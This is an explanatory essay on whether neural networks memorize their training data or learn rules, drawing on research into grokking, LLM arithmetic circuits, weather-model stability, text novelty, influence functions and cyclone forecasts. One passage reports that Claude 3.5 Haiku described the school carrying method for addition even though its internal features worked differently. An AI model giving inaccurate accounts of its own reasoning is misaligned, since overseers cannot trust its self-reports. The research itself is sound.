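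Domingos also concludes that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks learn new representations of their data. He argues that the network's design fixes the features, which are its gradients, and training only selects among them. However, the gradients change as the parameters change, so the similarity between two inputs depends on what the network has learned so far. Domingos notes that inputs far apart in the ordinary sense can be close by this measure, as all the peaks of a sine wave are, but a measure that groups those peaks together already encodes the fact that the wave repeats.

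Because the decomposition holds at every stage of training, it cannot show whether a network has memorized its examples or found the rule behind them. It can still help identify which examples mattered for an output, and influence functions estimate something similar in large models. To find out whether a network has memorized or learned the rule, researchers have to test it on new cases or examine its internal calculations. They can do both for very small networks.

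### A small network that went from storing to computing

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine is two because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

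Memorized answers help little with the test questions. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 50 comes after 49. A stored question that shares one number with a new question always has a different answer, so a system that copied the answer to the most similar stored question would be wrong whenever it matched on a shared number.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 passes through the data. They used *weight decay*, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step and so favors solutions that need only small parameters. The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions. After around 10,000 passes, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

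Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was doing. It places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles:

1. The network turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines them by the formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This gives the angle of the sum. Adding 113 means going around the circle a whole number of times, so the count starts again by itself.
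3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from every wrong one. For 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets the maximum total of 5, and no wrong answer can match it.

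Several checks support this account. Formulas like those in step 3 accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main calculating layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70 percent. If the network had been looking up stored answers, removing everything else should have destroyed those answers.

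The change from storing to computing was gradual, although the rise in test accuracy was sudden. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing the five frequencies from the network's output at different points in training and measuring the error on the training questions. During the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing and did not rely on these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them increased the error more and more as the circular method replaced the stored answers, even though the network's overall scores barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

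Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay. Both solutions answer the training questions, but weight decay favors the circular method because it uses smaller parameters. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of *regularization*, a measure that discourages complicated solutions. When they trained on enough of the questions, errors on training and test questions fell together, with no delay.

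This result is evidence against the idea that training on examples can produce only a store of examples. It doesn't refute Kambhampati, who was writing about tasks that require searching through possible solutions, and whose standard includes being able to check an answer. Modular addition is also an unusually favorable case because it has an exact rule, the data contains no errors, and the training set includes a sizable share of all possible questions. A language model learns arithmetic from scattered and sometimes incorrect examples while also learning from the rest of its training text.

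Even for modular addition, networks do not always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. Simple networks without attention layers used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circular features in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" effect, in which features that start from favorable random values become dominant.

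### Arithmetic in large language models

Nobody can run the same test on a large model, because it is hard to establish which sums its training text contained. About half a million additions of two whole numbers have a total of at most 1,000, and a model with billions of parameters could in principle memorize them all. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, therefore looked inside four models, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They describe the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in the most detail.

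They first found the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A small number of parts accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on the problems tested. A few attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, bring the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where later layers produce the answer.

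In those later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, mattered. Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as a small memory, following earlier work on transformers. Its input connections respond to a pattern, and its output connections then raise the scores of certain tokens. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for instance, the first number is even or lies in a certain range.

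Several neurons together can single out the answer to 226 − 68, even though none of them can do it alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could sort 91 percent of the important neurons into types that a person can recognize.

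To check that the heuristics produce the answers, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent on problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. They say accuracy did not fall further partly because several types support every answer. Switching off the neurons associated with a particular problem, across several types, reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random from unrelated types.

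Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined boost to the correct number was slightly smaller. Neither an exact procedure nor a full table of answers would have this weakness. The errors also do not look like those of a system that fails when it has no similar case.

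Nikankin and colleagues also followed the heuristics through the training of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model with published versions from many stages of training. The heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage where it performed well, and they developed gradually from there. The researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, so a switch like the one in the modular-addition network does not seem to have happened during the period they examined.

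Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize sums nor follow a single robust algorithm. A heuristic such as "results between 150 and 180" is a stored pattern, but it covers thousands of problems, including many that the training text probably never contained. Using several heuristics together on a new problem is a form of recombining, though the parts are properties of numbers and not pieces of text. They acknowledge two limits. They chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognize. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as one token, so a model that splits numbers into digits might work differently.

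A 2025 Anthropic study, published on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a memorized fact. The study used tools that isolate *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. One group of features estimates that the sum is about 92. Another group gets the last digit from the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

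The memorized part here is the table of one-digit sums. It has only a hundred entries, but the model also uses it outside addition problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995.

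The model could have memorized the citation, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature for 6 plus 9 and activated the one for 9 plus 9 in its place. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. This is stronger evidence than finding the feature active, because it shows that the sum helped to determine the year. The researchers do not know how the model recognizes that a citation requires addition or chooses which numbers to add.

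A stored result can also serve as a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also contribute to the correct answer, 27, when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. Kambhampati's description does not easily account for this reuse, because an intermediate result that never appears in the output is not part of a retrieved text.

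Both studies covered single-step answers from models released between 2021 and 2024. Models that write out a long calculation before answering may use other mechanisms, and a method that works for two-digit sums may not work for long numbers.

We cannot find out how the model got its answer simply by asking it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The features they had found active did not follow that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

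## Comparing model outputs with the training data

Nikankin and colleagues had to look inside language models to find out how they do arithmetic. A simpler test is to check whether a model's outputs are closer to its training data than new weather or new writing normally is. The researcher needs that baseline because any two January days, or any two business letters, have something in common.

### Two years of weather from nine models

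Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues tested nine neural weather models in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026). They started each model from the weather of January 1, 2021, and repeatedly fed its output back in for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. Nobody can forecast individual days that far ahead, so they checked only whether the output still behaved like weather.

Most of the models eventually produced unrealistic output. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after about eight days, and GraphCast's surface temperatures did so after 360 days. Pangu-Weather's values stayed bounded, but after about six months its surface temperatures lost the normal seasonal cycle. Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's SFNO stayed realistic throughout, except for humidity very high in the atmosphere.

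An analog forecast that copies or blends past cases cannot become unstable, because its values always lie within the range of the archive. FourCastNet and GraphCast must therefore have been doing something other than copying or blending by the time they became unstable. The stable models are harder to interpret, because a lookup would also be stable.

Lehmann and colleagues then started Aurora and SFNO from noise, giving each variable random values with the right average and spread but no spatial pattern. Both models gradually turned the noise into realistic weather maps, while AIFS and GraphCast produced only shapeless fields. Aurora also produced realistic weather maps within about 50 steps when it started from a picture of a cat.

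This is impressive, but an analog forecaster could do the same in one step. It would find the stored state nearest to the cat, however poor the match, and return the state that followed it, which is real weather. Aurora instead took many steps and passed through states that resemble nothing in the record, which is evidence against plain copying.

Five runs from different noise fields also produced five different sequences of weather, so the models were not replaying one memorized year. The spread among Aurora's runs was about as large as the spread in the training data for surface variables, but only a third as large higher in the atmosphere. Averaging stored cases would reduce the spread in this way. The comparison might also make the spread look too small, if the figure for the training data includes differences between seasons, which runs on the same date do not show.

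### The distance to the nearest stored state

To test directly for copying, Lehmann and colleagues found the two training states nearest to each generated state and divided the smaller distance by the larger. They counted a generated state as memorized if this ratio was 0.5 or less, meaning it was at least twice as close to one training state as to any other. For both Aurora and SFNO, the ratio stayed close to 1 for a whole year. They concluded that the stable models are not "mere stochastic parrots".

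The result is good evidence against copying, but it provides little evidence about blending or recombining. According to the formula of Platzer and colleagues, when states have 30 independent dimensions, the second-nearest state is on average only about 2 percent farther away than the nearest. Any state that is not a copy should therefore have a ratio close to 1, however the model produced it.

The average of two stored maps, for example, is equally far from both, so its ratio is 1. A map that takes its western half from one day and its eastern half from another would also have a ratio close to 1. Unequal blends are easier to detect because their ratios are lower, but a blend of three equally dissimilar maps with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 still has a ratio of about 0.7, which is above the threshold. A ratio near 1 is therefore evidence against blends that one stored state dominates, but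 not against blends of many states with similar weights.

Even for copying, the threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because the second-nearest state may come from the same spell of weather as the nearest. Suppose a model reproduces a stored state with an error as large as the change from that state to the next one in the record. If the error and the change are unrelated, the ratio is about 0.71, and the output would not be classed as a copy. The reported values were closer to 1 than that, so rough copying on this scale is unlikely too.

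The study lacks a comparison with new weather. Lehmann and colleagues could measure how far the real weather of 2021 to 2024 lies from its nearest training states, and check whether Aurora's output lies closer. Aurora's maps are somewhat blurred, which would bring them closer to training states in general, so they would first have to blur the real maps by the same amount.

Ten-year runs allow a comparison with real weather for temperature extremes, but not for distances. Hot spells in Aurora and DLESyM, another of the stable models, were generally milder than those in ERA5. Blending past cases would produce this pattern, but so would a learned rule whose training penalizes large errors, because such training favors less extreme forecasts.

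### January weather with a June date

Another experiment in the study looks more like lookup. Many neural weather models take the date as an input along with the state of the atmosphere. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of January 1, 2021, but set the date input to June 1. Within a few days, both models' forecasts had moved to normal June temperatures.

If June sunshine fell on a January landscape, it would first have to melt the snow and warm the ground and the sea, which would take weeks or months. The models skipped most of this. An analog forecaster who searches only past days from about the same time of year would make a similar mistake. If told in January that it was June, she would return June weather at once.

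Two further experiments support the view that these models get the seasons from the date. When Lehmann and colleagues kept the date fixed, the simulated weather settled into a state with no seasonal cycle. They also trained a small version of Aurora with no date input, and it ran stably for simulated years without any seasons.

None of this shows that the models forecast the next day's weather by lookup. The date and the weather always matched in the training data, so training didn't teach the networks which to use when the two conflict. A model can compute tomorrow's winds from today's and also have stored typical June weather. Other changes to the starting state test more directly how a model gets from one day's weather to the next.

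### Searching for exact matches in text

Exact copies are easy to find in text. A tool called infini-gram keeps a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase in a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this tool to trace a language model's output back to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in that text and ranks the documents that contain them. The method requires access to the training text, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots do not release.

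Exact matching also fails as soon as a word changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a competing method, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share. Exact matching therefore gives a lower limit on how much of its training data a model reuses.

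### How much generated text is new

Even a model that never copied would produce many short strings that occur in its training text. Researchers therefore compare how often strings of each length are new in model output and in human writing. In an early study of small models, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), most strings of five or more words in the models' output were new, and strings longer than six words were new more often than in the human text.

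Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the measurement on a larger scale. They generated 500 documents with the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia and searched its 334-billion-token training text for every string in those documents. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training text was collected.

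| Length of string | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia reused ten-token strings from its training text more than three times as often as people did, though most of its strings of that length were new. Many of the long copies were software licenses and standard lines of code, including one passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the training text.

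How original a model's output seems depends heavily on the text it is compared with. Merrill and colleagues also made the comparison with held-out test documents from the same collection as the training text. A quarter of those documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training text, presumably because of duplicates, so Pythia's output would seem more original than human writing by this measure.

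Novelty also depends on how the system chooses tokens. The figures in the table come from drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When Merrill and colleagues made the model favor its most probable tokens more strongly, only 71 percent of the ten-token strings were new. Larger models also reused more text. The average length of the longest match ending at each token rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the human text.

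These measurements rule out the idea that language models mostly copy long passages, but the models could still be recombining short pieces of their training text. The n-gram model that generated "the cat sat on the sofa" would also produce short strings that appear in its training data and long strings that do not.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial chatbots on ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a short story. The companies keep their training text secret, so Aerni and colleagues compared the answers with ten terabytes of web pages instead. They measured the share of each answer made up of strings of at least 50 characters, roughly eight or nine words, that also appeared in those pages. The average ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to just over 15 percent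 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing.

People writing on the same prompts usually had no overlap. The exception was movie reviews, where the human average exceeded 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. The chatbots' news articles about events before their training cutoff had almost twice as much overlap as their articles about later events. Common journalistic phrases would appear in both, so the difference suggests that the models had memorized some of the coverage.

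### Whole books

Some models have stored far longer passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words.

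*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting text from the same book from four commercial systems. The longest nearly verbatim passage was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. The systems reproduced other books less fully. For example, Grok 3 reproduced only about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3 percent of the book.

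Kambhampati's remark that language models have almost as much trouble memorizing as people do is clearly wrong for some texts. He is still right in general that they cannot guarantee an exact copy, because a user who has not seen the original cannot tell which passages the model has stored. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. Merrill and colleagues found that models predict a string better the more often it occurs in their training text, and the web has many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*. By contrast, no state of the atmosphere appears thousands of times in weather records.

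### Matching by meaning

A model can also paraphrase a training passage, which exact matching would miss. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared outputs with training text by meaning. They used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, with similar meanings close together. For each output, they found the 100 nearest training passages, compared each with the output in more detail, and divided the highest similarity score by the typical score for new human writing. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human writing typically is.

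Davydov and colleagues applied this measure to SmolLM, a family of small models with public training text. When the models continued a passage by a human writer, the first generation of models scored about 1 and the second slightly higher. The models stayed closer to their training data when they wrote with no prompt. This closeness extended over much longer passages than exact matching had suggested, although it mostly declined as the passages grew longer.

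The method measures the distance between texts much as meteorologists measure the distance between weather maps. But the distance depends on the network that produces the vectors, and two passages on the same subject will be close whether or not one derives from the other. Davydov and colleagues compensate for this with the human baseline, but the baseline cannot show which passages the model used.

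### Estimating what a passage contributed

An output may resemble a training passage that had no effect on it. To find out whether a passage affected the output, one could remove it, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. This would require a separate training run for every passage, so researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017.

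The influence of a training passage z on an output q is

I(z, q) = g(q)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the model's error on z and on q, each a list with one number per parameter. The T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final parameters. Dividing by H accounts for the fact that removing one passage will hardly move a parameter if changing that parameter would raise the error on many other passages. A positive score means that removing z would make q less likely. Without H, the formula would be very similar to the tangent kernel that Domingos uses.

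The influence function can misestimate the effect of removing a case. Suppose the model is y = wx and the archive is 1→2, 2→4 and 3→7. The best-fitting slope is 31/14, or about 2.21, so the model predicts 22.1 for x = 10. Without the third case, the slope would be 2 and the prediction 20, a drop of 2.1. The influence function estimates a drop of only 0.77, because its formula assumes that removing one case hardly changes the curvature of the loss, and the third case supplies 9/14 of that curvature. If the archive held the other two cases a hundred times each, the estimate would be within 2 percent of the true drop.

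A single passage is a tiny part of a language model's training text, so this error is usually small. But the Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, far too many to compute. The most common shortcut, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million.

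The formula itself is also in doubt, because it assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the error, and developers usually stop earlier. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an exact calculation would leave out chance. Training twice on the same data gives two different models, so the effect of removing one passage can be hard to separate from ordinary variation. Still, the paper shows that influence functions arise naturally from asking how the data affect the whole range of models that training could produce. For image generators, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the method found training pictures that mattered but did not accurately predict how much the results would change after retraining.

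### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training text, such as those that use "himself" or "herself" as in "the boy hurt himself". They trained one model on the full text and another on the remaining text, and kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. For those questions, a good method should identify the removed sentences as influential.

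The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten most influential sentences had the property. For "himself" and "herself", the figure was at most 30 percent, while a keyword search found such sentences every time. Many of the influential sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

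Facts were also difficult. At most 35 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one part, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." They suspect that one of their adjustments gave very short passages too much weight.

Influence functions are therefore roughly accurate, but the passages they rank highest often lack the property a researcher is looking for, so an answer's absence from those passages is weak evidence on its own. A difference in how often answers appear there for two kinds of question is more informative, provided the method is equally unreliable for both.

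### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of two Cohere models (7 billion and 35 billion parameters) with the training data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical problems. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both calculated the slope of a line between two points.

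Scoring the whole training text for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model, so Ruis and colleagues sampled five million passages of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They used EK-FAC and counted only some of the parameters, treating the attention heads as fixed. They also ignored the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, including cases where separate passages gave the answers to the individual steps.

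Ruis and colleagues checked whether the mathematical answers were missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found answers to individual steps in passages that had not ranked as influential. For the slope and equation problems, they found only three such answers, so the low figures are much weaker evidence there.

They also compared the scores of all five million passages between pairs of questions. A passage that influenced one slope problem tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such relationship. Questions that superficially resembled the mathematical problems but required no reasoning mostly showed none either, though similar formatting accounted for some of the effect.

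Many of the influential passages explained how to do the calculation. One was JavaScript code that computes a slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). The top 100 passages included the method, as code or a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the sample.

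### Learning a procedure or retrieving one

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is "unlike retrieval". They mean that the models learned from many examples how to calculate a slope and apply that method to new numbers.

One can also describe the same results as retrieval of a procedure. On Chollet's view, the word "slope" in a question selects a stored program, which then runs on whatever numbers the user provides. The influential passages would again be those that teach the procedure, and they would be the same for every slope problem, so the correlation between questions does not favor either description. Both descriptions rule out the cruder claim that the model finds a stored problem with the same numbers and copies the answer.

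A procedure that works on any numbers is a rule, like Chollet's stored programs. The remaining dispute is whether the model can choose the right procedure when the wording doesn't point to it, or adapt the procedure when the problem changes. The problems in this study were too simple to test that, because Ruis and colleagues deliberately chose types that the models got right at least 80 percent of the time.

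Ruis and colleagues also discuss a difficulty with their sample. If the training text was as large as Llama 2's two trillion tokens, they looked at about one passage in 800, so they would almost certainly have missed a worked solution to exactly the same problem if it occurred only once. Answers to factual questions were easier to find partly because the same facts occur in many places, so some of the difference between facts and mathematics may reflect how often the web repeats each kind of answer. Ruis and colleagues think the models are unlikely to rely on rare documents for such easy arithmetic. That is plausible for subtracting 4 from 7, since common documents contain the answer too.

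Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly on other models, but *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions on the later training stage that Ruis and colleagues left out. Difficult mathematics problems and easy programming problems were especially helpful, and each could improve reasoning in the other subject. This suggests that models learn something broader from such examples than one procedure for one type of problem. However, both studies simplified the analysis by treating attention as fixed.

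Experiments that change the training data avoid the weaknesses of influence functions. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), models were first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, and different kinds of sequence improved their performance on different reasoning tasks. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), such training also improved scores on tests of common sense. Those sequences contain no facts about everyday life, so the models could not have found the answers in them. They must have learned something more general, but this does not show how they use the ordinary text that makes up most of their training.

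*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that stores methods from past solutions and lets a model search them while it works on a new problem. The system improved several models' results in mathematics, science and programming. A stored method still applies when a problem's numbers change, unlike the next tokens that nearest-neighbor language models look up. But the model has to be able to carry out the method.

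No published study seems to have traced a neural weather model's forecasts back to individual training states with influence functions or a similar method. Doing so would be useful, and in some ways easier than for text, since GraphCast learned from about 57,000 states, while Ruis and colleagues scored five million passages. Researchers could also measure how closely each influential state resembles the one in the forecast. If the network works like an analog forecaster, the most influential states should be the most similar ones, from the same season and with storms in similar places, whereas if it has learned general rules of motion, influence should be spread over many dissimilar days.

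## Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training record

A forecaster who copies or blends past cases can never forecast a storm stronger than all of them, whereas a numerical model's equations apply equally to storms nobody has recorded. A network that correctly forecasts a storm stronger than any in its training record therefore cannot be copying or blending. A failed forecast could mean that the network is copying or blending, or that it has learned a rule that holds only over the range of its examples.

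Climate scientists use the term *gray swan* for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To test a network on one, researchers can wait for it to happen, or they can delete strong storms from the training data so that storms of that strength are unprecedented for the network.

### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a model that forecasts six hours at a time. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. In about a quarter of the ERA5 states from those years, the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which in ERA5 is roughly the pressure of a Category 3 hurricane, on a scale where 5 is the strongest. Real Category 3 hurricanes have much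 lower central pressures, but ERA5's grid is too coarse to show their centers fully.

| Training set | States left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All those with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals |
| Random | As many states, from the same seasons, but none with a strong cyclone |
| No Western Pacific | Those with a pressure below 988 in the tropical Western Pacific |
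| No North Atlantic | Those with a pressure below 988 in the tropical North Atlantic |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each training set, starting from different random parameters. The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours, their criterion for Category 5. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts for each training set.

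The networks trained on the full set and the random set forecast the storms fairly well, though both tended to make them too weak, so losing a quarter of the data did little harm by itself. The networks trained without strong cyclones did far worse. When they started a day before a storm reached 988 hectopascals, they tracked its deepening for about a day, but then the forecast deepening nearly stalled, with pressures barely dropping below 980. When they started a day after the storm had passed 988, they forecast that it would weaken.

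Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the fully trained networks reached Category 5, about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones kept Lee's pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Across all 20 storms, a few of these networks' forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

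The networks forecast global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms with similar accuracy, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Nothing in the forecast itself would have warned users either, and they would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

A blend of past tropical states would behave much like this, stalling near the edge of their range and returning to it when started outside. But the deletions may have directly caused some of the stall. Training compared each forecast with the next two recorded states, so Sun and colleagues also had to delete the two states before each strong one. Suppose cyclones near this strength deepen by 0 to 8 hectopascals in six hours, or 4 on average. If we discard every case that ends below 988, the remaining storms that start at 992 deepen by only 2 on average, and those that start at 989 by only 0.5. A network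 that fitted these cases perfectly would forecast that cyclones stop deepening near 988, even if it could extrapolate well from unbiased data. The natural record still includes the states leading up to its strongest storm, so a network might do better on a real cyclone slightly beyond the record than this experiment suggests.

The training set without strong cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in winter storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water vapor, and their strongest winds blow close to the center. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts, and their winds are often modest even when the pressure is very low. Evidently, the network did not learn from these storms that pressure could fall as low in a tropical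 cyclone.

Removing the strong cyclones of only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less than removing all strong cyclones. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast that all 13 tested storms in that ocean would intensify, and did as well as the fully trained networks on three of them. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did far better in that ocean than those trained without any strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising, because the inputs indirectly reveal where on the globe a storm is, so a network could have learned separate patterns for each ocean.

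They also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference in a cyclone approximately balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the center, V the wind around the center, g the acceleration of gravity, and f the strength of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. The forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometers of the center, about equally for networks trained with and without strong cyclones, so the violation cannot explain why only one group stalled. It is also evidence against the fully trained networks having recovered the equations of motion, since they forecast intensity fairly well without satisfying a relation that the storms in their training data obeyed.

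### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

On April 16, 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused insured losses of about $3 billion. According to ERA5, rainfall averaged 60 millimeters in 12 hours over a 100-by-100-kilometer square around the city. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 millimeters. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two neural weather models forecast the storm.

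GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimeters five days ahead and about 41 millimeters eight days ahead. FuXi, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai, got the timing and location about right five days ahead but forecast only about 25 millimeters, which rose to 44 millimeters in its one-day forecast. ECMWF's physical model also predicted the storm fairly accurately. GraphCast cannot have produced its forecasts by copying or blending past rainfall at Dubai, and neither can FuXi have produced its one-day forecast that way.

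Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can forecast such an event. In *extrapolation*, it learns from weaker events of the same kind and extends what it has learned to a stronger one. In *translocation*, it learns from equally strong events elsewhere. A model can do both, and apparent extrapolation may be translocation if nobody has checked the rest of the globe for equally strong events.

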